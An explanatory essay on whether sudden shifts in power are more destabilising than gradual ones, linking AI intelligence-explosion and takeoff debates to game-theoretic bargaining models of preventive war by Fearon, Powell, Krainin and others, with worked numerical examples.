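# Sudden and Gradual Shifts in Power: Stability, the Speed of Technological Change and the Case of an Intelligence Breakthrough

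## What counts as a sudden change, and what counts as instability

Power can shift when one state's economy outgrows another's, when a new weapon alters who would win a war, or when a revolution replaces the rules by which people gain office. Political scientists, historians and economists who study such shifts repeatedly ask whether speed itself matters, so that a change completed in a few months does more damage than the same change over several decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask the same question about AI, because some of them think a sudden breakthrough could give its owners a large lead over everyone else.

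The *balance of power* is how the ability to win a conflict, and so to get one's way in bargaining, is divided among rivals. Scholars often express it as a side's chance of winning a war, so a power shift might raise a country's chance from 50 to 70 per cent. The *rules* are the laws, institutions and shared expectations that determine how people win and use power and what limits they face. Either can change without the other. The atomic bomb shifted the balance of power in 1945, but the American constitution stayed the same. A coup can change a country's rules overnight without making it any stronger or weaker relative to its neighbours.

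A change's size, its speed and whether anyone saw it coming are separate matters, and people use the words "sudden" and "unstable" in several senses. Most people's first guess, that sudden shifts are the dangerous ones, is reasonable but doesn't make these distinctions.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

In the strictest sense, a sudden change is a *discontinuity*, a jump from one level to another with no steps between. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for hints about AI, measures the size of a jump by how many years early the progress came. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, and one invention now lifts it to 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

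Whether a change counts as sudden depends heavily on what the analyst measures and which curve the analyst fits to the earlier data. Nuclear weapons were a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the 1850s, came about 400 years early if one expects ships to grow exponentially, as the Royal Navy's largest warships roughly had. It came 11 or 13 years early if one instead fits those warships to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens ever faster. A trend can also steepen without a jump. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years across all land speed records, although the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year at about the time jet-propelled cars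 arrived.

People also call a change sudden when it happens faster than rivals can negotiate or respond, and in this sense it hardly matters whether power shifts smoothly or in a jump. Suppose country A's chance of defeating country B rises steadily from 50 to 80 per cent, and the two governments can renegotiate once a year. If the rise takes thirty years, each round of talks has to deal with a single percentage point. If it takes six months, all thirty points fall between one round and the next, so B must decide beforehand whether to trust A to be generous afterwards. This is the root of what theorists call a commitment problem. A true jump, on the other hand, can leave everyone plenty of time to prepare. Britain and China agreed in 1984 that Hong Kong would pass to China on 1 July 1997, so sovereignty changed all at once after twelve and a half years of preparation.

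Finally, a change may be too fast for institutions such as legislatures, courts, regulators and health services, which usually move more slowly than rivals do. A general staff can put forces on alert within hours, whereas the European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal (April 2021) into force (August 2024). An army could therefore have ample time to respond to a two-year shift that is too fast for a parliament.

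The pace of adaptation also differs between fields, so the same rate of AI progress might be tolerable in one and ruinous in another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) compares computer security with disease. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed them up together. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

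### Invention, deployment and recognition

Even when everyone agrees on how to measure a shift in power, it can be dated to when someone first makes the technology work, when someone uses it on a scale that affects power, or when rivals realise what has happened.

The shift in power brought about by nuclear fission looks instantaneous if dated from Hiroshima, but it took more than six years if dated from the discovery. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Jeanloz and Stubbs (2018), in *Governance and Security Through Stability*, recall that Albert Einstein drew President Roosevelt's attention to it in a letter of 2 August 1939. The United States dropped the first bomb on Japan six years and four days after that letter. The Soviet Union, a future rival, was watching for much of this period, and its intelligence services had word of British work on a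 bomb by the autumn of 1941.

With AI, deployment could instead come before recognition. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out, and could automate a large part of AI research before anyone outside could tell. Rivals would then see a sudden jump where the company had seen steady improvement. They may also react to a lead that does not exist yet. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Foresight is therefore not clearly a safeguard, because a government that sees a rival's breakthrough coming has time to attack as well as to negotiate.

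### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less.

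In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine what would limit the suddenness of an explosion rather than set a threshold of speed, since they regard any particular threshold as fairly arbitrary. AI can speed its own development by improving software, designing better chips and building more chips, and each of these feedback loops contains a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though refining an existing one takes much less. Getting new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. They conclude that an extremely sudden transition is unlikely and that an explosion driven by software alone has the greatest potential to be abrupt. Even with these delays, a rival government would struggle to negotiate a treaty in three months.

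*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's model of the process is a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

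Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI doubles the total effort while the work becomes 50% harder, progress runs a third faster (2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33). If the difficulty triples instead, progress slows.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed an economic test, reported by AI Impacts. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 per cent or so, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. A five-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's categories but could be slow by Christiano's test. Continuous progress can also be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that, in Christiano's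 view, progress is continuous so long as merely very powerful AI comes before incredibly powerful AI, even if the gap is short.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes another way in which measuring speed by output can mislead. AI might improve steadily for years but barely register in the economy until near the end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI accounts for about a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else stays flat. World output is up by 6 per cent after three years, has doubled after five, and is five times its original level after six. The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff fails the test for "slow" even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

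### Four outcomes that people call instability

"Destabilising" is at least as loose a word as "sudden". Writers apply it to four quite different outcomes:

- war, between states or inside one
- breakdown of government, when a state can no longer enforce its laws, raise taxes or keep order
- seizure of power by a few, when a person, party, company or country escapes the checks that others held over it
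- mass hardship, such as a large fall in incomes, employment or life expectancy

Evidence about one kind of instability does not settle questions about another, because they have different causes and can even move in opposite directions. A country with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, might face no war because nobody would dare to fight it, but the people it dominated would hardly consider the result stable. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a war between the great powers, yet incomes collapsed across much of its territory. So a statistical finding that fast-rising states fight more wars would not show whether fast economic reform makes people poorer, and a successful reform would not show that a sudden military lead is safe.

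People could also lose control of the AI systems themselves. Chan and colleagues rightly treat this separately from the erosion of checks on power, because a tightly controlled system could help a small group seize power, whereas a system that nobody controlled would not serve any group.

How long the danger lasts also matters. Some risks build up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, while others arise once, during the transition from one condition to the next. A slow transition may therefore be safer at each moment but more dangerous in total.

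### Power transition theory

The best-known academic account of shifting power and war comes from the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who set it out in *World Politics* (1958). An older tradition held that an even match between states keeps the peace. Organski argued the reverse. Peace holds best when one satisfied state is clearly on top, and the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger draws level; a rising state that is content with the existing order has little reason to fight. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), put more weight on the rules. The strongest states shape the international order to suit themselves, other states then grow at different rates, and the mismatch between who has power and who benefits from the order widens until, in most of his cases, a great war resolves it. Organski expected the challenger to strike. Gilpin also considered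 the declining leader, which may prefer a *preventive war*, one begun to avoid facing a stronger rival later. (A pre-emptive war is a strike against an attack that seems imminent. When Chan and colleagues write of "preemptive action" against a state on its way to a decisive lead, they mean what students of war would call preventive.)

The theory gives less support to gradual change than one might expect, because its central variables are how close the rivals are in strength and how dissatisfied the challenger is, not how fast power shifts. Researchers in the tradition often treat two states as equals while the challenger has between 80 and 120 per cent of the leader's strength. A challenger gaining 2 per cent a year on the leader stays in that range for about twenty years, compared with a little over two years at 20 per cent. If near-equality makes war likely, a quick overtaking shortens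 the dangerous period, but it also leaves less time to revise the rules before the challenger loses patience. The theory also rests on a narrow range of history. Xinru Ma and David Kang object in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that nearly all the cases its users analyse are European and later than 1820.

### When stability simply means slowness

One definition of stability would decide in advance whether sudden change is destabilising. In a volume from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, the physical scientists Jeanloz and Stubbs describe stability as a condition in which political, technological and economic change happens at a pace that lets governments adapt while keeping enough balance for steady progress. A disruptive technology, in their view, upsets this by bringing changes "too rapid for a governance system to keep up". They also call stagnation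 neither beneficial nor desirable.

Under these definitions, the claim that disruptive technology destabilises means only that changes too fast for governments to keep up with are too fast for governments to keep up with. No historical case could count against it, because if a government coped well with a very rapid change, that change was by definition not disruptive. The definition works as a goal for policy, which is how the two authors use it, but nobody can cite it as evidence that speed does harm.

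The same chapter says Cold War strategists wanted to avoid nuclear war, to remove incentives to start a war (*crisis stability*) and to remove incentives to enlarge or improve nuclear arsenals (*arms-race stability*). These goals are defined without reference to speed, so it makes sense to ask whether speed affects them. Jeanloz and Stubbs also claim that diplomats have managed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons and their delivery systems take years or decades to develop, which could turn out to be false. But in one of their examples, gradual change is the problem. They write that a campaign of cyberattacks might undermine a society until it amounted to an act of war, yet proceed too gradually to attract the public attention it needs.

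A researcher can fix this problem in two ways. One is to define speed in calendar time beforehand, for instance by counting as "faster than legislation" any change that takes less time than the EU needed for its AI Act, and then check whether deaths, coups or unemployment rose more after such changes than after slower ones. The other is to choose a measure of the outcome that doesn't include speed, and then compare fast cases with slow ones. Warnings about AI need the same treatment. The first risk Chan and colleagues list, capabilities that outpace society's capacity to steer and adapt, includes speed in its wording. They also fear biological attacks, lost jobs and strikes by rivals, which a researcher could count without referring to speed.

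## Bargaining models: how the speed of a power shift can cause war

A war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, leaving them less to divide. If both governments can roughly foresee how the fighting would end, they could agree to that outcome without fighting and avoid the losses. Theorists call their failure to do so the *inefficiency puzzle* of war. A rival's growing strength is no reason to attack if some treaty would leave both governments better off than war would, so anyone who claims that fast shifts in power cause wars has to explain why the governments fail to make such a treaty or keep to it.

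### Why some deal should always beat fighting

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two people who have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so every division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting would.

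The same reasoning applies to countries. If country A would win a war against country B with probability p, and the war would cost them the equivalent of shares c_A and c_B of the prize respectively, both would rather accept any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight. The width of this *bargaining range* is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both countries prefer to fighting.

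Fearon's result assumes only that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the prize is divisible. He doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, because governments can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even when a prize is indivisible, there is an arrangement both sides would prefer to war. Two countries with even odds of conquering a holy city would both do better to toss a coin for it, since the coin gives them the same odds and destroys nothing. But the loser of the toss might refuse to hand the city over.

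Ignorance can also prevent a deal. If both players in Fearon's example were certain of victory, each would hold out for at least $80. But Powell thinks ignorance explains some wars poorly. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain grew more confident about what kind of adversary it faced, and it fought because it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. Powell therefore studies governments that know each other's strength and foresee every shift in power. This helps with the question of speed because nothing in such a model comes as a surprise, so any remaining danger must come from the size or pace of the shift.

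### Promises that the stronger side will not keep

Fearon objects that the usual argument for preventive war, that a state attacks because it is declining, doesn't explain why the declining state would refuse a deal. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, and it has every reason to buy its rival off with concessions now and more later.

It refuses because it cannot rely on the later concessions. No court or police force can make the two governments keep a deal, so once A has grown stronger, it can stop making concessions and demand better terms. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it after growing stronger.

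Suppose, for example, that A and B share a territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but will have a 70 per cent chance from next year on. If B attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of holding a territory that yields 80, so war is worth an average of 56 a year to B and 24 to A. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 for B and 40 for A.

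From next year, though, A could get an average of 56 a year by fighting, so it will accept no less, leaving B at most 44. A can try to compensate B by handing over the whole 100 this year, which is 44 more than B expects from war. But every year after that, B would get at least 12 less than it would from attacking now. B therefore does better to attack unless it values next year's benefits at less than about 79 per cent of this year's. This can happen even if A is neither aggressive nor dishonest and would gladly bind itself to the 60–40 split if it could.

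### Powell's condition

Powell turns this reasoning into a general test. Let the prize be worth 1 in each period, let d be the share of it that a war destroys, and let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 given to next period's benefits relative to this period's. The present value of the prize over all periods is then V = 1 / (1 − δ). A's chance of winning a war is p now and p + Δ from the next period on.

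By fighting now, the two sides can secure on average

W_A(now) = p(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

W_B(now) = (1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

Next period A can secure more, because its chance has risen:

W_A(next) = (p + Δ)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

A will never settle for less than this, so from next period on B can hope for at most V − W_A(next). For the current period A can give B everything, which is worth 1. The best peaceful future that A can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[V − W_A(next)], and B fights if war is worth more:

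W_B(now) > 1 + δ[V − W_A(next)]

Since V equals 1 + δV, a little rearranging gives Powell's condition:

δW_A(next) − W_A(now) > V − [W_A(now) + W_B(now)]

The left side measures how much A's ability to get its way by force grows in one period. The right side is the *bargaining surplus*, what is left to share after each party gets as much as it could secure by fighting. War follows when the shift in one period is larger than the surplus.

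For very patient governments, whose discount factor is close to 1, the condition shrinks to

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, it becomes certain in the model only when A's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points in one period. A rise from 40 to 66 per cent is enough, but a rise from 40 to 64 is not. The threshold depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. It is just over 5 points if war would destroy 5 per cent of the prize, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points. A shift of a given size and speed may therefore cause war between two countries that expect a short war with little destruction, but not between two that would ruin each other.

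The derivation requires two parties, not necessarily countries, who cannot commit to future divisions, who can each use force or some other wasteful means to lock in a share, and whose relative power changes over time. Powell finds the same structure in earlier models of coups and democratic transitions, of long civil wars, and of politicians who place bureaucratic constraints on a policy to protect it from their successors. A ruling group that expects its opponents to be much stronger next year is in B's position, regardless of what the constitution promises it.

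### Striking first as a sudden shift

A *first-strike advantage* is the increase in a side's chance of victory from attacking first. Powell shows that it causes war through the same mechanism. Suppose whichever side attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning, and war again destroys a fifth of a prize worth 100. Attacking first is then worth 52 to each side, and no division of 100 gives both sides at least 52. An even split would still be better for both than war, which leaves only 80 to share, but each side would break the agreement so that it could attack first.

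The power shift arises from the decision to talk. A government that opens negotiations gives up its own first strike and leaves its rival free to make one, so in this example its chance of winning falls from 65 to 35 per cent without either side building a single weapon. If an attacker wins with probability p + f and the same state wins with p − f when its rival attacks, no division can keep the peace once

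2f(1 − d) > d

This is the same condition as for patient governments, with 2f in place of Δ. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, fighting breaks out only if a government's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first.

Gradual change offers little protection in this case. New weapons might take thirty years to create a large advantage for whichever side strikes first, but once that advantage exists, power can shift in the time it takes to carry out an attack.

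### When the prize is itself a source of power

In the models so far, A grows stronger for reasons unrelated to the dispute, such as faster economic growth. But sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength, as in Powell's examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Each concession then weakens the side that makes it and invites the next demand, so one might expect every such dispute to end in war.

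Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this expectation is mostly wrong. In his model, state A proposes a division of territory in each round, and state B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. If that chance changes continuously with territory, so that a small gain in land brings only a small gain in strength, war never happens. A asks for just enough to leave B indifferent between accepting and fighting. For B, another period of peace on its remaining land makes up for facing a slightly stronger rival next time. The more patient the two states are, the smaller each concession is.

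In Fearon's model, gradual change prevents war but does not necessarily prevent one country from absorbing another through repeated concessions. The concessions lead to a stable balance if extra territory improves the odds of winning a war only a little. But if it improves the odds a lot, the state that starts out smaller keeps giving up territory until it has little or none left.

The argument breaks down if power jumps. Fearon suggests this could happen at a river or mountain range, where even a small foothold on the far side brings a large military advantage. B then cannot concede any land there without making A much stronger. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 40 per cent while it stays on its own bank and 55 per cent once it holds anything across the river. Suppose also that A is dissatisfied with its present share, both states are very patient, and war would destroy a fifth of a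 prize worth 100. Fighting now is worth 60 per cent of 80 to B, or 48. If A makes all the offers, it will leave B with no more than B could get by fighting after the crossing, which is 45 per cent of 80, or 36, so B goes to war before A can cross.

The result depends on who makes the offers. If B makes them, A accepts 44, which is what it could expect to win by force after crossing (55 per cent of 80). B keeps 56, more than the 48 it would expect from fighting before the crossing, so it lets A cross. B would prefer to fight only if crossing raised A's chance of winning above 65 per cent.

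Powell uses this distinction to limit what the jump can explain. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can bring war if the states are patient enough. That is partly because Fearon treats the losses from war as a fixed sum, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of future benefits. If war instead destroys a share d of all future benefits, and the side giving ground makes the offers, only a jump of at least d / (1 − d) can bring war, or 25 points when d is 0.2. Powell thinks natural barriers rarely make that much difference. But if the side gaining ground makes the offers, a jump of any size can still bring war, even under Powell's assumption about losses.

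"Continuous" in this model describes how power depends on territory, not how quickly power shifts over time. The two states set the pace by deciding how much land changes hands in each round. The model therefore supports gradual change where governments can divide a transfer of power into small steps. Countries usually cannot choose how fast a rival's economy or laboratories advance, although later models let them bargain over the growth of power itself.

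### Slow shifts that add up

Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in power in one period, so whether it holds can depend heavily on the length of a period. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from a third to 65 per cent over a year. If a period is a year, the condition for very patient governments holds, because the rise is about 32 percentage points and the threshold is 25. If a period is a month, the condition fails in every period, because each rise is less than 3 points, even though the shift over the year is the same. A government would therefore see a strong reason to fight if it looked a year ahead, but none if it looked only a month ahead.

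Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, removes this weakness by letting the shift run over any number of periods. The reasoning follows Powell's. If peace lasts for T years, the most B could possibly receive is the whole prize in each of those years, followed by whatever A cannot then win by force. B prefers to fight at the outset if even this is worth less than war. Writing p_T for A's chance of winning after T years, that happens when

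p_T > [p + d / (1 − d)] / δ^T

When T = 1, this is Powell's condition. When T is larger, it can make war certain even though no single step in the shift is large.

In one of Krainin's examples, A starts with a one-third chance of winning, war destroys a fifth of the prize and the discount factor is 0.96 a year. An 82 per cent rise in A's chance within one year, from a third to about 61 per cent, is enough for war. A rise of about 9 per cent a year is also enough if it continues for twelve years. Pace still matters, because a total rise of 85 per cent makes war certain if it takes one year but not if it takes ten.

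The numerator of the formula is 1/3 + 0.25, or 0.583, so the final chance of winning that makes war certain is 0.583 / 0.96^T. The values in the table come from this calculation.

| Length of the shift | Final chance of winning needed | Average growth in that chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.61 | 82% |
| 2 years | 0.63 | 38% |
| 5 years | 0.72 | 17% |
| 10 years | 0.88 | 10% |
| 12 years | 0.95 | 9% |
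| 13 years | 0.99 | 9% |
| 14 years or more | above 1, so impossible | none is enough |

To cause war, a shift spread over twelve years must raise A's chance of victory by about 62 points in total, compared with 27 points for a shift completed in one year, though the rise per year is much smaller. If the shift takes fourteen years or more, even a rise to certain victory is not enough to cause war. A slow shift is therefore safer than a fast one of the same total size, but it can be as dangerous as a smaller, sudden shift if it continues long enough.

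Krainin presents the result as a link to power transition theory. Models limited to power shifts from one period to the next seemed to explain little about rivalries that develop over decades. In his model, which covers many periods, a declining leading state has a reason to fight because of the long-term trend, even if the next year's change is barely noticeable.

He also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose, with the same discount factor and the same cost of war, that both governments know A's chance of winning a war will stay at a third for ten years and then jump to 70 per cent in the eleventh. At the start the jump is too distant to justify a war, since a shift over eleven years would have to raise A's chance to 91 per cent. The condition for war is first met when the jump is four years away. Even then, B does best to wait and attack just before the change, because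 its odds do not worsen until then and it benefits from each year of peace.

### Why patience makes speed matter less

In these models, the speed of a power shift affects how much A can give B in advance. While A is still weak, it can give B a generous share of the prize, and a longer transition gives it more years to do so. These early transfers matter because B can keep what it has already received, whereas it cannot rely on any promise about the time after the shift.

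The more patient B is, the more willing it is to fight over a slow decline, because it gives more weight to the permanent loss that follows the years of payment. If B values each year at 96 per cent of the year before (a discount factor of 0.96), then with the costs and starting odds in Krainin's example, no shift that takes longer than thirteen years makes war certain. That limit falls to five years with a discount factor of 0.90 and rises to fifty-three with 0.99. As the discount factor approaches 1, the advance payments become negligible beside the permanent loss, and only the total size of the shift matters.

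The formula also applies to the earlier example, in which a state's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 80 per cent over either six months or thirty years. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize and the annual discount factor is 0.96. A six-month shift then leads to war if the final chance is above about 77 per cent, so a rise to 80 per cent is enough. If the shift takes thirty years, no final chance is high enough. But a sufficiently patient rival would fight in both cases, because the total shift of 30 points exceeds the threshold of 25 points.

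The formula assumes, however, that A can give B the entire prize in every year of the transition, and few governments could survive handing over everything for a decade. If A can give B at most three-quarters of the prize, then by the same arithmetic a ten-year shift in Krainin's example makes war certain once A's chance of winning reaches 72 per cent, rather than the 88 per cent in the table. The threshold for a one-year shift falls only from 61 to 59 per cent. If A can give B only what B would expect from a war, about 53 per cent of the prize, the threshold is 58 per cent however long the shift takes, and a slow transition offers no protection. These models therefore support the case for gradual change only if the rising side has something valuable to give and is willing to give it early.

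### Wars below the threshold

The model has no peaceful solution if either Powell's or Krainin's condition holds. War can also occur when neither holds, although peace is then possible.

The model's conditions give the declining state, B, the best terms it could hope for, because they assume that after the shift A takes only what it could win by force and leaves B everything that peace saves. This fits the preventive-war model that Powell takes from Fearon, in which the declining state makes every offer. A stronger A might well demand more. If A makes every offer, B gets only the value of fighting from a weaker position, and a very small shift is enough to cause war. If A starts with a one-third chance of winning, the discount factor is 0.96 and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the one-year threshold is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 27 when B makes the offers. As Powell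 puts it, bargaining power gives a state a cushion against adverse shifts. Real negotiations presumably fall between these extremes, so the model cannot supply a safe speed limit. Judging how often real shifts come near either figure requires statistics on wars.

Domestic politics can also prevent a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. Powell considers a governing faction that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it makes peace. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping office after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, and that whoever holds office enjoys nine-tenths of the country's resources. If the country has a 70 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, the foreign rival would concede up to 76 per cent of the territory to avoid fighting, but the faction would need about 92 per cent to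 choose peace. The dangerous shift in power here is between the government and its domestic opponents, and the balance of power between the two countries may not have changed at all.

War may not require a shift in power at all. The models above treat fighting as expensive and arming as free, which is unrealistic. Once Powell includes the cost of arms, a very patient government may prefer war if the fighting would destroy less than the two sides together spend each year on deterring each other, because victory would let it stop spending. President Eisenhower saw this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about paying for it forever.

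## Models with negotiation, deterrence and secrecy

In most of the models above, a rising state can buy off its rival with land or money but cannot control its own rise. Real governments can limit their rise by scrapping warships, pulling troops back from a border or abandoning a weapons programme, and their rivals can threaten war to make them do so. In models that include these choices, even a very large and rapid shift need not lead to war. Peace can still fail in other ways, several of which depend on what each government can see of the other.

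### Bargaining over strength as well as the prize

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't offer to rise less. In his first model, two states bargain over a territory in each of two periods, and a large enough jump in one side's chance of winning causes war, much as in Powell's condition. He then lets the states also bargain over a stock of military resources, whose division determines who would win a war in the next period, so every offer specifies a share of the territory and a share of the resources. This change alone makes every equilibrium peaceful, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

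The proof relies on a simple deal. If A has a 30 per cent chance of winning today, it can propose to take 30 per cent of the territory and leave the division of military resources unchanged. B will then face the same odds next period, so waiting does not hurt it, and both sides avoid the losses of a war.

A may not have to give up its whole gain. In the earlier case, A's chance of winning was about to rise from 30 to 70 per cent, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. With very patient governments, a peaceful deal was possible only if the rise was no more than 25 points. If A gives up enough weapons to stop at 55 per cent, a deal is possible again, and A still ends up much stronger than it began.

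The model's weak point is its assumption that an agreement can completely fix the next period's balance of power and that nothing else can make either side stronger. The result therefore applies to shifts in power that governments can cancel but has little bearing on others.

Governments have sometimes negotiated to prevent or offset a shift in power. After the First World War, the American economy had outgrown Britain's and the United States was building a navy to match. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and required the scrapping of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the 1770s, Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, and the first partition of Poland restored the balance by giving Austria Polish land. Such agreements don't prove that war would otherwise have followed. But Chadefaux suspects that there are many more cases that nobody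 recorded as negotiations, because a government that expects a hostile reaction may never try to grow so strong. The French minister Choiseul, for instance, kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's. If Chadefaux is right, the power shifts that historians can count are mostly the ones governments failed to prevent.

### Why a state may be unable to trade its power away

A state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. Suppose B is rising relative to C and also has a dispute with A. If B gives up enough strength to satisfy C, A will have a 70 per cent chance of beating B next period. If B fights C instead, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. A's chance of beating B would then be 30 per cent if B had won and 90 per cent if B had lost, an average of 42 per cent, which is 28 points lower than if B had satisfied C. In Chadefaux's three-player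 model, a patient B therefore chooses war when B and C's combined losses from the fighting would be less than about 28 per cent of what one of the disputed territories yields in a period. Chadefaux admits that leaving out alliances is unrealistic, and one between B and C might well remove the problem.

Domestic politics can also obstruct agreements. Many right-wing politicians and much of the army in Japan regarded the London Naval Treaty of 1930 as treason, and an assassin tried to kill Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had agreed to it, the same year. A later government can reverse an earlier one's concessions, so a rival has to guess the intentions of future leaders.

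Assets that are both useful and threatening are the hardest to bargain over. Economic growth pays for armies, for example, but few governments would slow it just to reassure their neighbours. Fearon found that two states can trade territory of this kind peacefully if each small gain in land brings only a small gain in strength, but he assumed that both value the future equally. Chadefaux shows that war can still occur when they value it differently.

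Suppose a territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year. In a war now, each side would lose 5 and have an even chance of holding the whole territory for both years. A, the declining state, cares equally about both years, so war is worth 95 to it. B, the rising state, cares only about this year. War is worth 45 to B, so it will let A have at most 55 this year. But if A holds only 55, its chance of winning a war next year will be 20 per cent, and it will get at most 25 then. Peace would bring A at most 80 in total, so it fights. If B were as patient as A, it could let A hold 70 this year. A might then have a 25 per cent chance of winning next year and receive 30, and each state would get 100 over the two years.

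Impatience on the rising side is therefore dangerous, because early concessions make a shift tolerable to the declining side. Chadefaux guesses that the worst combination would be a patient autocracy declining relative to an impatient democracy, but he says nobody can observe discount factors well enough to test this.

Finally, some kinds of strength cannot be divided or transferred. A state either has a first nuclear weapon or doesn't, and it cannot hand over experience or knowledge as it could a province. Chadefaux replies that knowledge and morale mostly multiply the effect of material forces, so a state can compensate by cutting its ships or troops. This is persuasive for a well-trained army but less so for a weapon that is decisive in small numbers, because the people who built the first few could build them again.

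### Surprise attack and the threat of a longer war

Disarmament doesn't remove every sudden shift in power. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as such a shift, and therefore as a form of the commitment problem. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that his explanation doesn't easily account for how wars end. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory. If the advantage of surprise caused the fighting, it should still exist when the two governments negotiate peace.

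They therefore model a war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. After the talks, each government decides whether to attack without knowing the other's decision. If neither attacks, the war ends. If both attack, either may collapse. If only one attacks, only the side caught off guard risks collapse. Peace holds only if a surprise attack would lead to enough further fighting to outweigh the attacker's possible gain.

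In the numerical example, each side starts with 30 units of resources and they dispute a prize worth 12, making 72 units in all. Each battle costs each side one unit and has an 18 per cent chance of destroying one side, in which case the other takes everything that remains. If neither side has been destroyed after twelve battles, they make peace.

After eleven battles 50 units are left, and an equal split would give each side 25. But a government that agreed to the split and then attacked would have an 18 per cent chance of taking the 48 units left after the battle, and would otherwise make peace one period later and keep 24. Attacking is therefore worth 28.3 units on average, more than the 25 from keeping the agreement, so neither side can trust the other and they fight again. That battle leaves 48 units, and an equal split would give each side 24. The next opportunity for peace after a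 betrayal is now seven battles away, which lowers the average return from attacking to just under 24, so the war stops.

The advantage of surprise is the same before and after the twelfth battle, yet peace is possible only after it, so a large and practically instantaneous shift in power is not sufficient for war. The difference is how much further fighting each side can credibly threaten. Neither can credibly threaten to fight to the end, because both would rather settle at the next opportunity. Each side knows this, which makes a surprise attack less risky. If the two sides could bind themselves to total war, peace would be possible after five battles instead of twelve. Because they can't, they spend 24 units fighting over a prize of 12, and each ends up with less than if it had given the prize away at the start.

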